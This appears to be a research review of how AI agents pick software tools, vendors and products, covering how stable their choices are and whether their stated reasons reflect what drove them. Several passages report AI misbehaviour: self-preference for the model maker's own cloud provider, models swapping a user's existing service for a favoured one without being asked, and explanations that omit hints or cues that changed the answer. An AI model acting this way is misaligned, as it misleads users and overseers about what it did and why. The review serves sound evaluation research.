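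For a later report, *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026), Amplifying gave the same prompts to Claude Fable 5. Fable chose custom code in 32 of its 45 picks for feature flags. But when the prompt asked which feature flag "service" to use, it chose the commercial service PostHog all nine times. All 32 custom picks must therefore have come from the 36 picks under the other four phrasings, a rate of 89%. The word "service" implies that the user wants an existing product, so it works like a constraint that rules out custom code.

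The language of a request can change which vendors an agent picks. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked three agents the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese, always from a US internet address. From English to Chinese, the share of answers whose main picks included a vendor serving mainly China rose from 1% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 1% to 33% for Kimi K3 and from 3% to 49% for GLM-5.2. In Chinese, the agents often gave separate advice for users inside and outside China, so they seem to have treated the language as a clue about where the software would run.

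This comparison also has a better baseline for chance, which is how often the top pick changes between two identical runs. Claude's top pick changed in 30% of the translated pairs, compared with 21% between identical runs. GLM-5.2's changed in 61%, compared with 35%.

### The project as an unstated instruction

The existing project affected the agent's pick more than rephrasing the request did. In the Fable report, the most common pick differed between projects in 13 of the 20 categories.

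| Category | Next.js application | Python service | Page with no server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Vercel 100% | Docker 43% | Vercel 47% |
| Sending email | Resend 86% | Custom code 60% | Resend 47% |
| Testing | Vitest 80% | pytest 100% | Vitest 80% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui 100% | not tested | Mantine 100% |

The project forces some of these changes. Vitest tests JavaScript, so it can't be used for a Python project. But the interface component libraries shadcn/ui and Mantine would both work in either web project, and Claude Opus 4.8 recommended shadcn/ui where Fable installed Mantine. The project therefore seems to have changed Fable's preference between the two, although there were only 11 picks in one project and 10 in the other.

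These projects differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which feature the agent responds to. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, changed one thing at a time. They asked four coding agents to add a function to a small web service and left six choices open, such as whether to return an ID as a number or text. The tests accepted either option. When the project contained no relevant examples, all four agents favoured the same option for each choice. When all the existing functions used the other option, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials.

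The prompt in those trials included an instruction to follow the project's conventions, so the agents were partly doing as instructed. But they had to decide which files to take those conventions from. They adopted the alternative 96% of the time when it appeared in three files that dealt with the same kind of data as the new function, but only 4% of the time when the three files dealt with a neighbouring kind of data.

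A written rule could override the existing code. In a test with two agents and two of the choices, agents given a rule that took priority over the code produced working code with the requested option in 59 of 60 trials. They did so in 38 trials when given a sample of the desired code without the rule, and in none when given no guidance. Deleting a few files from a project can therefore make a coding request vaguer, so researchers can't keep the request equally specific just by keeping its wording the same.

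Agents working on established projects may rarely face a choice as open as those in Amplifying's tests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, an outside package that the project did not already use. This suggests that defaults matter most at the start of a project. It doesn't show that agents avoid new packages, because many of the changes probably didn't need one.

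### Why agents write their own code

Custom code made up 21.4% of Fable's picks, compared with 12% for the three earlier models together. The extraction rate also rose, to 94%, but that doesn't explain the change, because custom code's share of all responses rose from 10% to 20%. Amplifying attributes the rise to newer models' greater tendency to build custom code.

An agent may also write its own tool because it can't sign up for an existing service. In one login task, Fable explained that the commercial service Supabase needed an account and keys that only the user could create, so it wrote a temporary version that Supabase could later replace. If that explanation is accurate, the choice shows what the agent could finish alone, not what it thought best. Giving the agent working accounts for several services would show whether it still writes its own version when it could use one of them.

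The test projects also had no users or traffic, which makes simple code more reasonable. Fable named a specific product as a later upgrade in 53 of its 163 custom builds. For all 16 caches it wrote, that product was Redis, a widely used program for storing data in memory. A researcher could describe the same project as having many servers and see whether Fable then installed Redis immediately.

### Tools from the agent's own maker

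In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave 60 prompts in 12 categories to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. The two agents had the same top pick in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code. Ong counted any response in which the agent wrote the feature as custom code, regardless of the tools it mentioned, which may have raised that number.

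The agents differed sharply on two tools, each acquired by one of their makers. Codex picked OpenAI's Statsig in 27% of responses about feature flags, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Anthropic's Bun in 63% of responses about software for running JavaScript, compared with 13% for Codex. Ong warns that this doesn't prove deliberate steering. With only two agents, the effect of ownership can't be separated from the effects of their other differences. At least one of the prompts also asked for "something faster than what we have", which favours a newer tool.

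Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, used a better control. They gave 20 programming tasks to ten models whose makers have ties to a cloud provider and three models with no known ties, then calculated:

bias = (model's share of choices for its own provider) − (untied models' share for that provider)

If Google's translation service is chosen because it is the most popular, models with no tie to Google should choose it often too, so subtracting their rate removes the effect of popularity. After this subtraction, six of the ten models still had a significant bias towards their own provider when they wrote code from a single prompt, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When they built whole projects as agents, the bias reached 39.2 points.

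Early choices also seemed to last. In the strongest case, when the first file used the model's own provider, 90.3% of the choices in later files for unrelated tasks went to that provider too. That figure includes any files where the model would have chosen that provider anyway. A developer might also prefer a single provider to keep everything on one bill. Still, an agent's default choice in the first file can become existing code that it follows in later ones.

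*The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models sometimes replaced a service already in the user's code with one from a provider they favoured, even though the user had not left the choice of service to the model.

### A default that doesn't suit the job

In Moore and Moore's tests, asking for professional-level output was enough to move agents from Canva to Adobe. Older models often failed to adjust in this way when writing code. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to start five projects for which Python is a poor choice, mostly because it runs slowly. For one of these, a trading platform that had to respond with very little delay, seven of the eight models used Python more than any other language.

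Across the 40 combinations of model and project, Python was the most common language in 23, and no model ever used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. The models could often name better options. When asked to rank languages for each project, they put the language they used most in first place in only seven of the 40 combinations. These models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are too old to show how current agents behave, but the test is worth repeating because it shows whether models abandon a default when the request contains a reason against it.

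### Options that nobody listed

In the hotel tasks, Kireyev knew which rooms a model had rejected. A coding agent produces its own list of candidates, so a tool can lose at two stages:

P(picked) = P(named) × P(picked, if named)

Ong's counts allow this calculation for the two acquired tools.

| Tool | Agent | Named | Picked, if named | Picked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig | Codex | 41% | 65% | 27% |
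| Statsig | Claude Code | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Bun | Codex | 73% | 18% | 13% |
| Bun | Claude Code | 97% | 66% | 63% |

Both agents usually mentioned Bun, so most of the gap arose at the second stage. But a mention is only a rough sign that an agent considered a tool, since the agent may weigh options without writing them down or add alternatives after it has decided. If an agent never mentions a tool, a researcher can't tell whether it rejected the tool or didn't think of it. In the February study, Ong and Vikati found that answers about hosting rarely even mentioned Google Cloud or Microsoft's Azure.

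This also rules out an ordinary logit choice model, which requires data on the options behind each choice. Researchers can list options in the prompt, as Catal and colleagues did in some prompts, using documented alternatives in a varying order. But a list changes the task, because the agent no longer has to think of the options itself. Comparing prompts with and without the list would show how much of a default comes from which options the agent thinks of and how much from how it compares them.

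Even a complete list of options would be hard to score. The options overlap, since PostgreSQL is a database and the company Neon sells hosting for it. Fable mentioned Neon in 33% of its database answers but never picked it. Custom code isn't a single option, because its quality depends on what the agent writes. Unlike a hotel's price, which is on the page, a tool's drawbacks may appear only months later.

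In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had the two agents build the same web application in 12 sessions. The prompts specified the features but left most security decisions open. To protect stored passwords, Claude Code used the outside package bcrypt in all six sessions, while Codex always used functions built into the programming language. A reviewer could accept either method, so this looks like a difference in default preference. In two sessions, Codex also wrote its own code for login tokens, and its Python version left out a recommended check.

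Neither agent ever limited repeated login attempts, a common defence against password guessing that the prompts didn't mention. The finished code can't show whether they decided against a limit or never considered one.

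## How far defaults hold across models, versions and repeated runs

Claude Code used bcrypt in all six sessions, which looks like a stable default. Most of the results so far are less consistent, with an agent making the same choice in perhaps 45% or 60% of trials. An agent's choice can change when the user repeats or rewords a request, when the company updates the model, or when a different model replaces it.

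These four kinds of variation are easy to confuse. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how models analyse customer feedback, counts a difference as run-to-run variation only if the prompt, the data, the provider's settings and the route through the software all stay fixed. Repeated runs of an agent that searches the live web rarely meet that standard, because the agent may find different pages each time.

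### Two ways to reach 60%

Suppose researchers record 100 bookings in which an agent chooses between hotels B and F, and 60 go to B. The table shows two invented examples of how this could happen.

| Bookings | B's share: one model that varies | B's share: five models that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 (model 1) |
| 21–40 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 (model 2) |
| 41–60 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 (model 3) |
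| 61–80 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 (model 4) |
| 81–100 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 (model 5) |

The single model has a weak preference for B, and a user who repeats the request has a 48% chance of getting the other hotel:

1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48

Each of the five models makes the same booking every time the request is repeated, so the 60% reflects only which models were tested. Adding a sixth model that always books F would lower it to 50% without changing any model's behaviour. The same would be true if the five groups were five wordings or five versions of one model.

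In the hairdryer tests, the Dyson's 51% share for fine or colour-treated hair is ambiguous if it pools all four agents. Each agent might choose the Dyson about half the time, or two might nearly always choose the Dyson and two the Shark. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting each model's share separately, along with how often two runs of that model agree.

### Repeating a request and rewording it

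Several studies collect lists of recommendations instead of single purchases and measure how much two lists have in common. Jaccard overlap is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two five-brand lists that share three brands have an overlap of 3/7, or about 0.43.

Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, used this measure for almost every kind of variation. The researchers, who work at the company Unusual, gave GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests such as "best CRM" (software for managing customers) and let both models search the web. They ran 50 prompts 30 times each within a day, then tested rewordings of about 20 prompts.

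| Comparison | Average overlap of recommended brands |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50–0.61 |
| Same prompt, other company's model | 0.33 |
| Reworded prompt with the same meaning | 0.29 |
| Broader or narrower prompt | 0.13 |

Changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" altered the recommendations about as much as switching between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jack and colleagues say rewording changed them more, but their margin of error for rewording (0.22 to 0.36) includes the figure for switching providers.

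The last row comes from a specificity ladder that runs from "CRM" to "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people". Recommendations should change as the user adds needs, but more than half of the drop from the first row to the last also appears when the rewording adds no new needs. A researcher who compares one vague prompt with one specific prompt will therefore credit the added detail with changes that rewording alone might have caused. Using several wordings at each rung would separate the two effects. The size of the wording effect is uncertain here because the repeats and the rewordings used separate sets of prompts.

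More reasoning didn't make the recommendations more repeatable, although it weakened some position effects in shops. Jack and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model settle on an answer when only one is correct, whereas many brands could reasonably answer "best CRM".

Consumer chatbots seem to vary even more. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked each of three services 117 real shopping questions three times, usually a few hours apart. Overlap between repeats averaged 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for Google's AI Overviews. These figures are too low because the count treated "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. Jack and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing brands.

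Agents look almost random under a stricter measure that counts two lists as different if even one brand in ten changes. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that SparkToro found ChatGPT and Google's AI search returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. How often a brand appeared across many queries was steadier than its rank, which is a good reason to describe a default as the share of runs in which a brand appears.

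An agent's general approach also seems to be more stable than its specific choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that repeated answers differed in whether they named any product for 11% to 13% of questions, but in whether they called one "the best" for 27% to 40%. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 1,140 runs of agents that used software tools. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the agents scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for giving those tools the same inputs.

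Some of the variation comes from the web. In an older test, *Why AI Product Recommendations Keep Changing* (Vikati and Ong) found that ChatGPT's repeated answers overlapped by 14% when it searched the web and by 31% when it relied on its training. Tests on copied websites and mock shops avoid this variation, so their results should be easier to repeat, but they can't show how often a user on the live web would get the same product.

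### When a model changes

During the ACES experiments, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues gave the new version the same listings, changing only their positions. Placing a product in the top row slightly lowered the odds that the preview version would buy it (weight −0.071, odds × 0.93), but nearly doubled the odds for the new version (weight +0.586, odds × 1.80).

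The update also changed which products sold best. The most popular office lamp went from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. Kenmore's share of washing machine purchases fell by 25.6 percentage points, although its listing had not changed.

Results can also shift when the model's name stays the same. Allouah and colleagues ran their main experiment in early August 2025 and again in late September. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash's weight for the top row went from 0.344 to 0.659, which raised the multiplier on the odds from about 1.4 to 1.9. Google may have changed the model or the software around it, but the experiment can't show which.

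These changes happened over weeks or months. Claude Code's growing use of custom code is another example of such a change. A measured default therefore describes a model at a particular time and may not carry over to the next version.

### Different winners and shared picks

In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of its fitness watch trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it in about 25%. If each share comes from 200 shuffled pages, as in the experiment on product titles, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

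Claude might have bought the Fitbit 45% of the time because it always buys it when the watch is in a favoured position and always buys something else when it isn't. In that case, it would make the same choice each time it saw the same page. To find out, researchers would have to show some of the shuffled pages more than once.

Models from the same company can also disagree. Manic (2026), in *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog*, had three Claude models choose from the same 20 products on the shopping platform Shopify. Over 1,980 picks, the models never agreed on the top product.

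Moore and Moore seem to have found the opposite, that different agents often pick the same products. When one of their four agents picked a product in response to a broad request, there was a 73% chance that at least one of the other three picked it too. All four chose the same top product in nearly a quarter of cases.

Matching at least one of three other agents is much easier than matching a particular one. Suppose each agent makes one pick per request. Out of 100 picks, about 25 then match all three other agents, 48 match one or two, and 27 match none. Two agents would therefore agree between 41% and 57% of the time:

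- lowest: (25 × 3 + 48 × 1) / 300 = 41%
- highest: (25 × 3 + 48 × 2) / 300 = 57%

This range fits the results of Vikati and Ong, who found 47% agreement between ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

Models can also share many picks without sharing a favourite. Imagine three models that choose among products X, Y and Z.

| Product | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Y | 30% | 40% | 30% |
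| Z | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Each model has a different top product, as in the Shopify test. But if each model picks once, independently of the others, any pick has a 55% chance of matching at least one of the other two. Adding a fourth model with no top product raises this to about 70%, close to the 73% that Moore and Moore report. The two findings could describe much the same behaviour. To compare them properly, researchers would need each model's share for every product, not just its top product.

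### The products on offer

The options also affect how much agents agree. Models differ widely in how they trade price against quality, even within the GPT-5.4 family, so a choice between B at $240 and F at $195 will divide them. If the site adds a four-star hotel in Midtown at $190 with a guest score of 8.9, frugal and quality-seeking models should all book it, because it is cheaper than both and has a better score. Agreement would then jump even though the models' preferences hadn't changed.

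Amplifying compared projects of the same type across the 2,430 requests to Claude Code and found that the three Claude models had the same top tool in 18 of 20 categories, all except caching and real-time features. These models agreed far more than the ones shopping on Shopify, possibly because many kinds of software have an established standard, such as GitHub Actions.

Agents may also agree because they consider only a few products. Moore and Moore suggest that narrow searches explain part of the overlap in their tests. Giving every agent the same complete list of products would show how much they still agree when they don't have to search.

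### Direction and strength

Models tend to agree on what they prefer but differ in how strongly they prefer it. They largely prefer the same websites, but a preferred shop's label swayed some models far more than others. Models choosing hotels generally favour lower prices and better reviews, but how much they would pay for a better review differed about sixteenfold.

Whether models share a default depends partly on the attribute. A model would learn from almost any training data that buyers like low prices and high ratings, and from many sources that Walmart is cheap. There is no such obvious reason to favour the third column of a page, and models differ even in the direction of their column preferences, as well as disagreeing about hotel chains. Agreement therefore seems most likely where models could have learned the same thing about an option, though no experiment has tested this across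 all these attributes.

### How many runs to report

According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro's study left open how many runs are needed for reliable figures. The number depends on the claim being made. If an agent books hotel B 60% of the time, it will book the same hotel in all three of three runs 28% of the time, so three identical picks are weak evidence of a stable default. Studies with three runs per prompt can still estimate an average across many prompts, but they provide little information about any single prompt.

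Jack and colleagues calculate that with 30 runs, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The margin falls to 10 points with about 100 runs and to 5 with about 400. Measuring the gap between two models to within 10 points takes about 200 runs of each.

These numbers apply to one exact wording. For a claim about a type of request, a researcher also has to sample wordings, and the standard error of the average share is roughly:

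standard error = √( s²/W + p(1 − p)/N )

Here p is the average share, s is how much the share typically varies between wordings, W is the number of wordings and N is the total number of runs. Suppose p is 60% and s is 20 points. Two hundred runs of one wording give a standard error of about 20 points, while 20 runs of each of ten wordings give about 7. Both designs use 200 runs, so the improvement comes entirely from using more wordings.

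Researchers need repeated runs because many newer models don't let them turn off randomness. Kireyev set the temperature to zero in his hotel tests. But Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions reject any change to the temperature, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't support the setting, according to company guides quoted in spintax.site's *Why AI product descriptions all sound the same* (2026).

### Which version made the choice

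Identifying what a researcher tested takes more than the model's name. In its comparison of coding agents, Amplifying recorded the model and the software that ran it, such as Opus 4.6 in Claude Code 2.1.78. For a shopping agent, the record should include the dates of the runs, the exact prompts, the reasoning setting, the tools available, the user's location and a copy of every page the agent saw.

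Researchers should also state how they accessed the model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to a consumer chatbot and then, a fraction of a second later, to the same company's API, which developers use. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their cited websites for OpenAI and 15% for Google. The settings and possibly the models also differed, so the access route may not fully explain the gap. Still, a default measured through an API may differ from the one consumers get.

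Sometimes the exact version is impossible to establish. For example, ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model is answering. When the researchers asked, the reply named GPT-5.6 Luna, but they could not verify this. In such cases, a researcher can report the service and the date but shouldn't attribute the default to a particular model.

Companies also retire old versions, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, so later researchers may be unable to repeat the test. Publishing every individual choice as well as the averages would at least let others check whether a 60% share came from one model whose choices varied between runs or from several models that were each consistent but differed from one another.

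## Whether stated reasons explain the choice

Agents usually explain their choices, but the stated reason may not be what caused the choice, so reading explanations may not replace hundreds of runs. Suppose an agent books hotel B and gives its guest score of 8.6 as the reason. That reason would be easy to fault if the user had asked for the cheapest room, but a vague request doesn't specify which attribute should count. The agent may have booked B because of its score, because its higher price suggested a better room, or because it was at the top of the list. An agent that always picks the top hotel could cite better reviews when B is on top and a lower price when F is, and both statements about the hotels would be true.

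*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it names what actually caused the choice. Faithfulness comes in degrees, since an agent may name only one of two causes. Testing faithfulness requires a check that could prove the explanation wrong, and finding the explanation sensible is not such a check.

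### Reasons that don't match the action

Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared what agents wrote with what they did next. They labelled an action aligned if it carried out the stated value, partial if it followed a weak or indirect substitute, and misaligned if it contradicted or ignored the value. When Sarah valued tradition, some agents wrote that they would look for family-owned or long-established cafés, but then searched for coffee shops, filtered for more than four stars and took the first result. Others wrote about the environment but chose an item with a bigger discount. The agents that chose discounted headphones over cheaper pairs called the purchase frugal.

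These mismatches have several possible causes. The prompt asked agents to discuss Sarah's value, so an agent that mentioned tradition may only have been following that instruction. The star filter could also have been a poor attempt to find a traditional café. The labels are uncertain too. The three researchers each reviewed different parts of the data, so it is unknown how often they would have agreed.

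Labeling a reason as aligned doesn't show that it is faithful, either. An agent given no guidance might say it bought headphones because they were affordable when it actually bought them because they were first on the page.

### General principles and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, looked for a gap between the principles that models endorse and the choices they make. They wrote 23 general questions about subjects such as risk, fairness and dating, each with two competing principles, and asked each one in ten paraphrases. They then gave the models concrete situations, changing one factor at a time. A model's stated preference is how often it endorsed a principle in general, and its revealed preference is how often it acted on that principle. The deviation is the difference between the two:

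D = | P(principle in a concrete situation) − P(principle in general) |

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten phrasings but acts on it in five of ten situations, D is 0.4. Gu and colleagues also calculated the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the same example, using the base-10 logarithms that their figures imply, it is:

0.5 log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.22

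| Model | Average deviation | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.697 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.355 | 0.424 |

The models' deviations were similar, but Gu and colleagues concluded from the KL divergence figures that context had a deeper effect on GPT-4.1's internal principles. That doesn't follow, because both measures use the same answers. Some of the KL figures also appear to be wrong. On one risk question, GPT-4.1 reversed itself completely, so the formula gives infinity, but the published value is 2.514. On another, Gemini has a deviation of 0.312 and a KL divergence of 0.000, which is impossible if both describe the same answers. The plain deviations are therefore safer to use.

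In one example, GPT-4.1's explanation left out the factor that seems to have changed its choice. The model agreed that people put attractiveness before financial success when choosing partners. Playing Peter, it chose a very attractive partner who earned $70,000 over an average-looking one who earned $90,000. Playing Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the higher earner. This doesn't necessarily contradict its general answer, which was about what people do, not what Kate should do. But only the names and genders had changed, and when asked why, the model cited compatibility and stability and didn't mention gender.

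Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but excluded it from the comparison. It made choices in concrete situations, but it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, even when told to pick a side, so in most categories it had no stated principle to compare with its choices. They attribute the neutrality to training that avoids commitment, but neutral answers would also be accurate if the model had no general preference.

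Forcing a model to state a preference can create some of the apparent gap between its stated values and its choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values and let them give neutral answers ("depends" or "equal preference"). The models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general questions. Dropping those answers raised the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's stated ranking and its forced choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation for many models to around zero or below, since few decisive choices remained.

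### Hints that models don't mention

An explanation is easier to check when the researcher has planted the cause. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints at an answer. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In an earlier experiment that Young summarises, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

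Small differences between these rates mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a shopper who sees only the final answer learns much less about what influenced it.

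According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. The explanations of older agents such as GPT-4o may therefore be less faithful than those of current ones. But a model that often mentions one kind of cue may not mention another kind as often. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent might similarly mention a product's low price, a respectable reason to buy it, but omit that the product was first in the list.

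Researchers can also search for unmentioned causes that they didn't plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to suggest possible influences, then varies the inputs to see which ones change decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Across three decision tasks and seven models, the system found known biases, such as gender and race in hiring, and new ones, such as Spanish fluency and the formality of an applicant's writing.

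### Comparing the named attribute with many choices

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) studied choices much like the hotel bookings. Models chose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and said which attribute had mattered most. The prompt gave the goal as the best outcome for patients over five years but didn't specify how to weigh the attributes.

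The researchers fitted a logit choice model to the choices in 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. To find each attribute's contribution to the predicted choice, they multiplied its weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. They called the attribute with the largest contribution the driver. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1.5. If the chosen drug is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, the contributions are 2 and 3, so safety is the driver.

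The equation predicted 80.4% of the choices, and the attribute that the model named was the driver 61.0% of the time. Much of this match could arise simply because the models named plausible reasons. If the levels were drawn at random, the chosen option would beat the other on only one attribute in about a quarter of problems, so any sensible reason would match the driver. When the equation predicted the choice correctly, a model that named a random attribute in its choice's favour would match the driver roughly 60% of the time. The actual rate in those cases was at most about 76% (61.0 / 80.4), so the models' reasons do seem to contain some information about what drove their choices.

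Near-ties between attributes explain some of the mismatches. When the two largest contributions were nearly equal, the agent named an attribute other than the one that contributed most to the choice 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one contribution was clearly larger.

### Preferences that researchers put there

A fitted equation can be wrong about what drove a choice, so some researchers train known preferences into models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos based on five attributes, including ceiling height, with weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

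After training, the models' choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They then trained the models on correct reports for some characters and tested them on other characters. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the models' choices.

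| Preferences | Model | Before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled by the researchers | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's own | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The original models had never seen the characters' choices, and their reports correlated with the instilled weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain how the trained models knew those weights. It could explain the models' reports about their own preferences, which are closest to an agent's defaults. A model that assumes most people like large condos may choose large condos and also report that size matters. In that case, the report would not be evidence of how the model made the choice.

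Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, separate these possibilities by calling a report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if it also arises from the process it describes. They repeated the training with Qwen3 models and found that choices and reports improve at different times. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they never trained the model to report. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose about as well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. An agent that chooses consistently may therefore still give unreliable reasons.

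Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of the trained network mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same stored information as the choices. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial agents.

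### Changing the attribute the agent named

Researchers without that access can change the page and see whether the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent can book B, at $240 with a score of 8.6, or F, at $195 with a score of 8.2. The test has four steps.

1. Make the vague request 100 times with B on top, recording each choice and reason. The reason has to name an attribute, because "good value" could refer to price, quality or both.
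2. Repeat the 100 runs without changing anything, to see how much the choices vary by chance.
3. Change only the attribute the agent named. If it cited the guest score, lower B's score to 8.2, the same as F's.
4. Restore the score and change something the agent didn't mention, such as position, by putting F on top.

The table gives invented results for three agents that all cite the guest score when they book B.

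| Page | Agent 1 books B | Agent 2 books B | Agent 3 books B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, B on top | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Original, repeated | 78 | 81 | 79 |
| B's score lowered to 8.2 | 15 | 77 | 45 |
| Original scores, F on top | 76 | 22 | 48 |

With 100 runs per page, the difference between two pages has a margin of error of 11 to 14 bookings. Agent 1's choices depend on the guest score and hardly at all on position, so its explanation is faithful. Agent 2 mostly books whichever hotel is on top, so its explanation is plausible but not faithful. Agent 3 responds to both score and position, so its explanation is true but incomplete. On the original page, the three agents were indistinguishable in both their choices and their reasons.

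A faithful reason can still fail this test if something else would have led the agent to the same choice. If B also had an extra star, an agent might book it for its score and keep booking it for its stars after the score fell. The test therefore works best with options like B and F, where the attribute the agent names is the chosen option's main listed advantage.

A single edit can also change two things. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment with hints, where switching the hint changed both the suggested option and whether the hint matched the answer the model had to explain. Similarly, lowering B's score to 8.2 removes its lead over F and may also take it below a cut-off the agent uses, such as 8.5. Raising F's score to 8.6 removes the lead but leaves B's score unchanged. An agent that books B because it scores higher than F should respond to both edits.

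Freedman and Toni ran a version of this test on 314 choices where the model named an attribute other than the driver. Removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. When they instead set an attribute to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%. Some of these changes were probably due to chance. When they repeated the same problem, also varying the order of options and attributes, two runs led to different choices about 27% of the time. The named attribute may therefore have had little influence in these cases.

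### When asking for a reason changes the choice

Tests that ask an agent to explain its choice show its usual behaviour only if it would make the same choice without explaining it. In Kireyev's hotel tasks, chain-of-thought reasoning lowered agents' willingness to pay. ACES required agents choosing from a screenshot to explain each purchase before making it, so those results describe agents that explain themselves first.

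Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, measured how much asking for a reason affects answers to a survey about affordable housing. Three models answered the same questions with a choice only, a choice followed by a reason, or a reason followed by a choice. The choices given after a reason differed from the choice-only answers in 20.6% to 35.3% of comparisons, depending on the model. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, so identical prompts would sometimes have produced different answers too.

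Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between gambles and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical justification. Explanations affected every model's choices, but reasoning models changed less than conversational ones. Choices were usually closer to the highest expected payoff with a one-sentence explanation than with a mathematical justification or no explanation. The paper also cites evidence that putting reasons into words can change people's preferences.

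Language models write one word after another, so a reason written after the choice cannot have caused it. The request for a reason might have, because it is already in the prompt. If the agent writes its reason first, the reason can influence the choice and so is more likely to be a real cause, but the agent may then choose something it would not otherwise have chosen.

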